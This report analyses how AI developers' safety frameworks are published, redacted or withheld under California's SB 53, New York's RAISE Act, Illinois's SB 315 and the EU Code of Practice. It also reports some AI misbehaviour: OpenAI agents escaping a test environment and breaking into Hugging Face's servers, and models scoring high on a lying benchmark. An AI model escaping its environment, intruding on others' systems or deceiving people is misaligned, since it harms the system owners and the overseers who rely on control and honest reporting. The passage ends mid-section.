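# Thin public AI safety frameworks and undisclosed internal safety procedures

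## Safety frameworks and the laws that made them binding

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, and a model escaping its developer's control. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish one, follow it, and be truthful about whether they follow it. The European Union, New York and Illinois have also adopted rules that affect these companies.

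Because companies can be fined for breaking a published promise, these duties may lead them to publish vaguer promises and keep the working detail in internal documents. Observers disagree about whether developers do this, and about whether anyone is worse off if they do.

### What a framework contains

In most frameworks, the developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for it, and promises to add protections or hold the model back if a model has it. The level of ability that triggers the protections is called the capability threshold.

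OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a typical capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes extracts from the framework. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with only a basic technical background) that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The baseline is what novices could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have suitable security controls while developing a model that reaches this threshold, and "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before releasing it.

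A reader can learn a good deal from these sentences about what worries OpenAI, but not which test OpenAI runs, what score counts as meaningful assistance, or how small a risk is small enough. Such answers are operative detail, meaning content specific enough for someone to check whether the company followed it, such as a numerical threshold, a required safeguard, a deadline or a named decision-maker.

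Before any law required frameworks, they already differed in how they set thresholds. In December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, METR noted that xAI and the coding company Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other companies, while Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds, citing flexibility. General wording alone therefore does not prove that a company was responding to legal risk.

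METR proposed the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven covered protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Each company wrote its own commitments and could change them at any time.

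### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill. The law covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

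California's frontier AI law focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a frontier model materially contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). The harm must also result from the model helping someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

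The adherence duty is a developer's legal duty to follow its own framework. *California § 22757.12* (2025), as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies after assessing a model, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, its response to safety incidents, the risks of using its own models inside the company, and the internal governance practices that ensure the rest is carried out.

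The verb "approaches" matters because it lets companies decide what to say about the topics the legislature listed. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that the law does not specify the standards or methods that go into a framework, but a company must follow the ones it sets out. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The drawback of this flexibility is that each company writes the standard by which the state will judge it.

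A company can also change the standard, including by loosening a commitment. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Under the truthfulness duty, no frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about how it implements or complies with its framework. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it "was reasonable under the circumstances".

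The exception covers only statements. It gives a company that wrongly but reasonably believed it had completed every required test a defense if the state accuses it of misleading the public, but not if the state accuses it of skipping a test its framework required. In this respect, an honest mistake carries more legal risk for a company when it breaks a specific commitment than when it leads to an inaccurate press release.

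Only the California Attorney General can sue to recover penalties, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. A large developer can incur a penalty by failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report a safety incident, or failing to comply with its own framework (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2026). An earlier draft of the bill would have required third-party audits for some systems, but legislators removed that provision. The Attorney General therefore has to learn of breaches in other ways, such as from a company's own publications, an investigation or an employee.

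California can also challenge safety claims under laws other than SB 53. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists the suit's claims, which include an allegation that OpenAI made false or misleading public statements about the safety of its models. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The allegations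 are unproven, but if the claim about misleading statements succeeds, a company could be liable for a misleading safety promise even if it published the promise outside the framework that SB 53 requires.

### The other jurisdictions

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. The chapter's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), signatories have been expected to comply since August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement starts in August 2026. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

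Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, in the law firm Davis Polk's summary (2026). Its revenue threshold matches California's, but its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration of developers has opened and that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17.

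Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework and audit duties start a year later. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, and penalties are capped at the same $1 million and $3 million as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

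California's SB 53 is currently the only one of the three state laws in force, and it is the clearest example of how a developer's duty to follow its own safety framework works.

### Four documents that can exist side by side

An AI developer's safety policy may be spread across up to four kinds of text, and the legal consequences of breaking a commitment depend on which kind contains it.

The designated framework is the document a developer names as meeting its legal duty to publish. Both of SB 53's duties apply to it in full.

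A voluntary policy is a safety document that a developer publishes alongside the one it names as its legal framework. OpenAI and Anthropic each have both. On a plain reading of SB 53, the adherence duty does not cover voluntary policies, because it requires a developer to comply with "its frontier AI framework". The truthfulness duty can still apply. If a developer states in a voluntary policy that a safeguard is in place when it is not, that may be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because a company can sincerely intend to do something and later drop the plan.

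California's rules on frameworks do not require a regulator-held version, which is a fuller text that a developer gives to a public authority but withholds from the public. When large developers redact a framework, they keep the full text themselves. They do send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

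Internal procedures are unpublished documents that specify what staff should test, what counts as a pass, who decides and what happens next. Every company that takes its framework seriously needs them, because a phrase like "meaningful assistance" is too vague to serve as instructions for a laboratory test.

If a designated framework contains no testing deadline, the company may have set one in a secret staff manual, or in a voluntary policy that is public but not covered by the adherence duty. It may also never have set one. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the framework alone. They call for different remedies, and disclosure would help only if the company has a secret deadline.

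### The incentive

The state can penalize a developer for breaking a specific commitment in its designated framework, but may not be able to if the commitment appears only in an internal document. Suppose a company's designated framework says it will retest its models for biological-weapons risk every three months, and the team runs one round of tests three weeks late. The company has failed to comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General may seek a penalty. If the framework had promised only to test "regularly" and the three-month rule were in a staff manual, the same delay would carry the same risk, but the company would have broken only an internal rule.

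Two other features of SB 53 also give companies a reason to keep detailed rules out of their published frameworks. First, a company that materially relaxes the three-month rule in its framework has to publish and justify the change, but it can rewrite a staff manual without telling anyone outside. Second, California protects workers from retaliation when they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law, and Kodama and Chen include violations of a published safety policy as an example. An employee who reports a breach of the manual has a less obvious claim to that protection, unless the breach also points to a specific and substantial danger.

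The strength of this pull is uncertain. A single maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue that makes a developer "large", so the fine alone would hardly determine how such a company drafts its documents. An investigation and a public finding that the company broke its safety promises could matter more. A developer also cannot leave everything out, because a framework must cover all ten topics to comply.

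The truthfulness duty prompted a similar argument in the comments under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the statute. One reader objected that the ban on misleading statements rewards companies for avoiding the subject of catastrophic risk. Others pointed to the good-faith exception, and a commenter posting as tlevin answered that companies cannot stay silent because the law makes them publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The objector replied that companies still have that incentive where speech is optional, as in interviews and blog posts. Tlevin's answer depended on the law requiring "sufficiently detailed" publication, which tlevin thought it probably did, depending on how the state implemented it. Without that requirement, a company could fulfill its duty to publish while remaining vague.

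Critics of thin public frameworks argue that they prevent accountability because their commitments are too general for anyone to show that a company broke them. Defenders of internal procedures argue that detail belongs in internal documents, which staff can make precise and revise quickly without every line creating legal risk. Others argue that the public does not need to see the detail as long as regulators and external reviewers with access to unpublished material can check the company's conduct against it.

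## What the laws let developers leave unpublished

An AI developer can lawfully withhold safety details from the public by describing its practices in general terms, redacting passages, or sending information to a government office that must keep it confidential. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU Code of Practice each allow some combination of these methods. The four differ most in whether anyone outside the company sees the full text.

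### General descriptions

SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for describing how a developer "approaches" the ten required topics. A company can cover capability thresholds by stating them, or it can argue that describing how it chooses and reviews them is enough.

Legislative staff read the requirement loosely. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis for a September 11, 2025 hearing, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers would only have to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. ZwillGen, a law firm, read the new statute more strictly. Its guide, *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), says developers may need to update their published protocols to meet "the level of specificity mandated by SB 53". The guide cites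 no provision that mandates such a level, and the committee's reading fits the wording better.

A stronger argument for the strict view rests on SB 53's definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A staff manual for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon fits that definition, so the state could argue that the company has to publish it. The company could reply that the law requires a document that "describes how" it approaches each topic, and that a description of a protocol can be much shorter than the protocol.

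New York's legislature used firmer wording for the same ten topics. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, a large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). Kodama and Chen conclude that RAISE requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 does, but how much more is unclear because the act does not define "in detail". The opening findings of the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), support a demanding interpretation. There, the legislature complains that some developers do not provide consistent and sufficient information, and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures".

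The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) returns to the verb in California's law, requiring a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" the ten topics.

More states may copy this wording. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), urged states to pass laws that "mirror one another" and warned against "policy creep". Lehane lists "public disclosure of those assessments and their results" among the elements the three state laws share, but the statutes require a developer to publish only summaries of its risk assessments and results.

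The EU Code is stricter about some parts of a framework than others. Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a "high-level description" of the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk. The company must also describe and justify its criteria for judging a risk acceptable, say when it will run extra tests during a model's life, explain who is responsible for what, and estimate when its models will reach the next risk tier. Measure 4.1 requires these tiers to be measurable, but the company need only outline the protections required at each one.

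### Redaction

SB 53 lets developers redact any document they publish to comply with its transparency section, including both frameworks and the transparency reports released with new models. A developer may remove what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law.

The company must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years. In Counsel Stack's text of the clause, the company has to give this description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so the description can be vaguer if a full explanation would help an attacker.

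No agency approves redactions in advance, so the company initially decides which are necessary, though the state can dispute its decision. The permitted grounds do not include avoiding embarrassment or avoiding being held to a number. The penalty clause applies to a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a framework with unjustified redactions arguably does not qualify.

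Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, seems to have expected companies to rely on redaction. His statement in the committee analysis describes developers publishing their frameworks "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". ZwillGen advises legal teams to work out which parts of internal protocols or test results they can safely withhold, and cautions against redacting so much that the disclosure loses its value. Both imagine a company that starts with a detailed text and removes passages, but SB 53 does not require companies to write a detailed text in the first place.

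New York and Illinois adopted California's redaction clause almost word for word, including the five-year retention period. Each of the three states has a different rule on who else may see what the company removed.

The version that New York's legislature first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), let companies redact the public copy of their safety protocol but required them to show state officials, on request, a copy with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". The legislature repealed that version before it took effect and replaced it with one modeled on California's law. The new text does not give officials that right. It does allow the state office that administers the act, part of the Department of Financial Services, to consider rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks, but it is unclear whether such a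 rule would cover the unredacted text.

Illinois will instead give auditors the right to see unredacted versions of all documents that large developers publish under the act. This right begins in 2028 and belongs to the independent auditor each large developer must hire. The developer may impose conditions, such as making the auditor read the material on company premises or restricting note-taking. It then publishes the auditor's report with "appropriate redactions" and sends the state the same redacted copy.

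Illinois officials can ask to see the audit report, but the act lets the company give them a redacted version. A separate clause exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests. The drafters evidently thought officials might sometimes obtain one, although the act does not entitle them to it.

### Confidential filing

All three state laws also require large developers to report confidentially to the government on the risks of using models inside the company, for example to write code or carry out AI research. A dangerous model used this way can cause harm before any customer has access to it.

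California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries it receives to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's Public Records Act.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these risk assessments public. In July 2025, the bill required developers to publish "detailed safety and security protocols" covering their testing procedures, risk assessments and mitigation strategies, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill that month. It returned to the committee on September 11 because members had "substantially amended" it on the Assembly floor, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in the hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

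The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the amendments and attributes them to opponents' concerns. They replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries, changed "safety and security protocols" to "frontier AI frameworks", simplified what developers had to disclose, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee cautions that some groups may not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments were printed only late the previous week.

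Under SB 53, a company's public framework must describe how it approaches the risks of using its own models, and how it reviews safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. The findings stay confidential. The company must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. If it uses a powerful model for months without releasing it, SB 53 does not require it to publish any assessment of that model during those months.

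New York and Illinois also keep internal-use summaries confidential and exempt them from public-records requests, but they give officials somewhat more control than California does. A California developer can replace the three-month reporting schedule with another reasonable one by notifying the state in writing. New York's state office must agree to the new schedule, and Illinois has a similar provision. The New York office may also share the summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who enforces the act. The California committee's analysis describes a power to share incident reports and employee reports, but not internal-use summaries.

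A little of this information may eventually reach the public in aggregate. Officials must produce annual reports from 2028 in New York and from 2029 in Illinois, and these can include anything the officials consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, except trade secrets and other sensitive material. California's equivalent report, due from January 2027, covers critical safety incidents.

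### The EU's fuller copy for the regulator

The EU Code requires signatories to disclose much more to the regulator than to the public. Under Measure 1.4, a company that has signed the Code must give the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, unredacted access to its framework. It must do so within five business days of internally approving the framework or an update.

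Even an unredacted copy of the framework may lack detail, because the Code allows companies to describe many processes at a high level. The AI Office therefore depends on other documents for operational detail. The most important is the Model Report, which a company normally submits by the time it puts a model on the market. In it, the company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. It must also provide all relevant test results, explain how it scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

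Measure 10.1 covers material that the AI Office can request. Companies must keep detailed descriptions of their models, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management, but they don't have to collect these records in one place until the AI Office asks for them.

The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish a summarized version of their framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, the Code's term for the large-scale dangers it covers. The measure does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the company makes the first judgment. A company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine its safeguards. Unlike the three state laws, Measure 10.2 does not require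 it to describe or justify what it removed. A company need not publish a framework summary if all its models count as no riskier than an accepted reference model.

A company that has not signed the Code may still have to disclose a lot to the regulator. Kodama and Chen quote EU guidelines under which such companies may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply with the AI Act.

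The main terms of the four sets of rules are as follows.

| Rules | What is public | What the developer may remove | Who sees the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; summaries of risk assessments for released models | Trade secrets and information sensitive for cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal reasons, with a description and justification | The developer, which keeps removed passages for five years; no routine government access |
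| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Framework that describes practices "in detail"; the same summaries | Same as California | The developer, for five years; a state office may consider rules requiring frameworks to be sent to it |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework from January 2028) | Framework; the same summaries; redacted audit report | Same as California | The developer, for five years, and an independent auditor; the state gets the redacted audit report |
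| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, where necessary | Material that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information; no duty to explain removals | The AI Office, which also gets unredacted Model Reports and further detail on request |

### One pass mark under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer builds safeguards to stop its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Before release, testers make 1,000 attempts to get around them. The developer's internal rule allows release only if five or fewer attempts succeed. Nine succeed, and the developer releases the model anyway.

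In California, the outcome depends on how the company wrote its framework. If the framework states the limit of five, the company has broken a public promise, and the Attorney General may seek a penalty.

If the company included the limit but redacted it, it has probably still broken the law, because it must comply with its framework and the redaction clause changes only the published copy. The public would know that a limit existed but could not tell that nine exceeded it, though an investigator could ask for the retained text.

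If the framework says only that the company releases models when their safeguards are "sufficiently robust", the company can argue that a 0.9% success rate meets that standard. The limit of five appears only in a staff document, which the redaction clause's five-year retention rule does not cover.

The company also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases the model. It could truthfully report that testers "rarely" got past the safeguards, but claiming that the safeguards had "met our internal standard" would be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. So the unpublished limit can still create legal trouble, but mainly if the company refers to it.

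The company would have a harder time defending the phrase "sufficiently robust" in New York. The state's act requires the company's framework to describe in detail how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The Attorney General could argue that a detailed description includes the standard for passing. If a court agreed, the company could face a penalty for publishing an inadequate framework, even if all its models passed their tests. The company could reply that the act doesn't mention pass marks. It could also include its pass mark and redact it, if one of the permitted grounds for redaction applies.

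**Illinois.** If the company had redacted the limit, its auditor would see the number and could report the breach. If the company had omitted it, the auditor might still come across it, because the act grants access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and an omitted limit is not part of that framework. The act also requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, and the auditor could mention the episode there. The company would then make the initial decision about what to redact from the report before the public and the state received it.

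**The EU.** The company could leave the limit out of its framework, because the Code requires measurable tiers for a model's capabilities but only an outline of the safeguards for each tier. The AI Office should still learn about the nine successful attempts from the Model Report, which must include the relevant test results and explain how the safeguards hold up against attack. No measure expressly requires the company to disclose a pass mark for safeguards, but the company would struggle to justify the release in detail without saying what result it considered acceptable, and the AI Office could request records of the decision. The public might see only a general statement that the company had tested its safeguards and found the remaining risk acceptable.

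### Why omission is easier than redaction

In the three states, a company may redact a passage only for one of the permitted reasons. It must tell readers that it has removed something, explain why as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. A journalist can then ask about the missing passage, and the state's Attorney General can challenge the justification.

If the company never put the limit of five in its framework, it has no redaction to mark or justify, and readers can't see that anything was left out. The company's duty to follow its framework also doesn't cover an omitted limit, though it probably still covers a redacted one.

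A company that wants to keep a detail private therefore has a reason to leave it out of its framework instead of redacting it. This is an inference from the wording of the laws, not evidence that any company has done so. A company may also leave a number out because it changes its tests too often for a published document to stay current, or because it has not yet chosen a pass mark.

New York's "in detail" requirement discourages omissions, since a company that leaves out too much risks a penalty for an inadequate framework. If the state enforces the requirement strictly, redacting a sensitive number could become safer than omitting it.

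New York's legislators considered stronger measures against omission. An early draft of the RAISE Act on the New York State Senate's website would have required enough detail for a third party "to readily ascertain" whether the company had followed its protocol. That standard is close to a definition of operative detail, and a framework that promised only "sufficiently robust" safeguards would probably not have met it. The version the legislature first passed did not include the clause.

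The New York State Senate's text of that version kept two related provisions. Companies had to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure. They also could not knowingly make materially misleading "statements or omissions" in or about the documents the act required. The 2026 replacement has neither. Like California's law, it bans false or misleading statements and does not mention omissions. On a plain reading, a company that leaves out its pass mark breaks that ban only if the omission makes something it published materially misleading.

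## The case that a thin public text defeats accountability

Critics of thin frameworks argue that a company's duty to adhere to its framework is meaningless if the framework omits a pass mark, because the company can't violate a commitment that doesn't specify what it requires.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, makes this case in the most detail. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the group's findings on Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and concludes that companies tend to set aside safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Gallagher blames incentives, not negligence. A company that pauses falls behind its competitors, so a company that writes its own rules and judges its own compliance has reason to be lenient in both.

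### What outsiders can do with a specific text

Critics can argue that a published threshold is too high. In its framework of August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Any reader can object that a model could lie almost half the time and still pass. If xAI had promised only that its models would be "sufficiently honest", critics would have had no number to dispute.

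Outsiders can also compare what a company does with what it promised. A week after publishing the limit, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. This dispute was possible only because outsiders knew both the limit and the score.

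State officials depend on such comparisons. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) expects enforcement to rest on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. A journalist or an employee needs to know what a company promised before noticing that it did something else. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. An employee who saw managers skip the advisory group could point to that passage, which would be much more useful than a promise of "appropriate governance".

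When one company publishes a detailed framework, people can also demand the same detail from others, because outsiders can compare public texts but not undisclosed staff manuals. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compared the leading developers and called Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed. It found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers.

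Critics care about common standards because they doubt that a company can stay strict on its own. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher argues that Anthropic's earlier policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, not because it was too demanding.

Finally, people can notice when a company changes a published rule. Suppose a developer raises the number of successful attacks it tolerates from five to twenty per 1,000 attempts. If the limit is in its designated framework, the change is almost certainly material, so SB 53 requires the developer to publish and justify it within 30 days. That requirement does not cover staff manuals, so the developer could quickly make the same change there without telling the public.

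The 30-day rule is a modest protection. As ARI observes, a company can discard a commitment just by publishing an updated policy, and SB 53 sets no test for how good the justification must be. But publication does let people object. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, publicly explained that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".

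Karnofsky's explanation also poses a problem for the critics, because a precise public threshold with a burdensome consequence gives a company a reason to misjudge its own test results. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure. Gallagher sees the pressure as a reason to have someone other than the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

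### Why an audit may not help

Gallagher supports independent audits, which Illinois will require, but argues that they cannot make up for a weak standard. An auditor compares a company's conduct with a text, so a company whose text demands little will pass. Gallagher's example is the framework Anthropic designated under SB 53, which the company published alongside its more detailed voluntary policy. In Gallagher's view, Anthropic designed the designated framework to be easy to pass, so an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it.

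ARI reads SB 53 as allowing even a framework that says, in effect, that the company does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. An auditor would then have to report that the company had followed its framework.

Gallagher looks to financial accounting for a remedy. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator, writes the rules that auditors apply to public companies, so the companies are not audited against rules they wrote themselves. No similar institution exists for AI yet, but Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a system in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to develop technical methods for achieving them.

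The policy writer Dean Ball counters that SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength, since policymakers cannot keep up with the technology. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write the technical rules, but thinks the companies are also disqualified by their record.

The argument about hollow standards is sound, but it is weaker where auditors may examine more than compliance with the framework. An Illinois auditor must also assess a company's internal controls, and could criticize weak ones even if the company had followed its framework exactly. The argument also combines complaints about vague frameworks with complaints about precise but lax ones, which need different remedies. xAI's 50% limit was precise, and critics could still call it far too generous. More detail would make a vague framework clearer and reveal any lax standards in it, but someone with authority over the company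 would still have to raise those standards.

### What happened when firms kept safety knowledge to themselves

The critics' strongest historical evidence comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of experts whom Governor Newsom asked for advice in September 2024. The report examines industries whose companies knew more about the dangers of their products than they told the public.

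In 1954, tobacco companies funded public statements that stressed uncertainty about the harm of smoking, although their own private research had confirmed it. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required only a line on each pack stating that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and companies lobbied against anything stronger. Lawsuits eventually exposed the evidence, and a 1998 settlement required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

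Oil companies followed a similar course. A report that the American Petroleum Institute commissioned in 1968 linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980, the institute published an optimistic booklet about expanding fossil fuels, six months after an engineer had warned its internal task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments needed access to what the companies knew and needed independent experts to verify their claims. They write that "transparency alone is insufficient" because a company can distort public understanding even when evidence is available.

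They also say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and they note that many AI developers have called for transparency.

The comparison is also limited because tobacco and oil companies concealed findings about harm, whereas a developer with a thin framework may publish its test results and withhold only the procedures behind them. The history therefore supports disclosing results more directly than disclosing procedures. In practice, though, the two are hard to separate, because a reader can't tell whether a result is reassuring without knowing the pass mark.

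### Google's unpublished tests

On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons more before answering. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its Frontier Safety Framework to run evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

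Google released the update without a model card, its usual summary of a model's abilities and safety tests. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists none dated between December 17 and February 19. When Google released an earlier version of Deep Think in August 2025, it published a card describing a safety review under the framework, as The Decoder reported.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch". The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google later corrected its first statement. Its position was that the framework did not require new tests, but that Google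 had run some anyway and would share them shortly.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticized the missing safety report. He worried that companies that disclose risks attract scrutiny while those that publish nothing escape it.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and thezvi reports that the updated Deep Think turned out to be a configuration of it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. The model stayed below Google's "alert thresholds", which serve as early warnings, in every area except cyberattacks. There it passed the alert threshold, as earlier models had, but not the higher level that Google treats as critical.

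These results support Google's claim that the update was safe to launch by its own standards. For a week, however, users had access to the model while outsiders had only Google's word that it met those standards. Google also left the alert threshold for a set of AI research tasks out of the card, although it referred readers to an earlier report for more details. It reported only that the model had scored 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, and that this was below the threshold.

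Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the criticism of Google was misplaced because anyone willing to pay for enough computation could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered. He wanted developers to measure what a model can do at a given cost, such as $1,000 per task. By that measure, releasing Deep Think would probably not have changed the risk much. Brown was responding when people still believed that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and his defense is weaker for a new model. His proposal would also help the critics if companies publicly committed to it, because outsiders could check whether they tested at $1,000 per task.

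### Had OpenAI's models reached "Critical"?

OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model carried out the July 2026 break-in that California later sued over. Outside experts asked whether the models had crossed the highest threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems on its own, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

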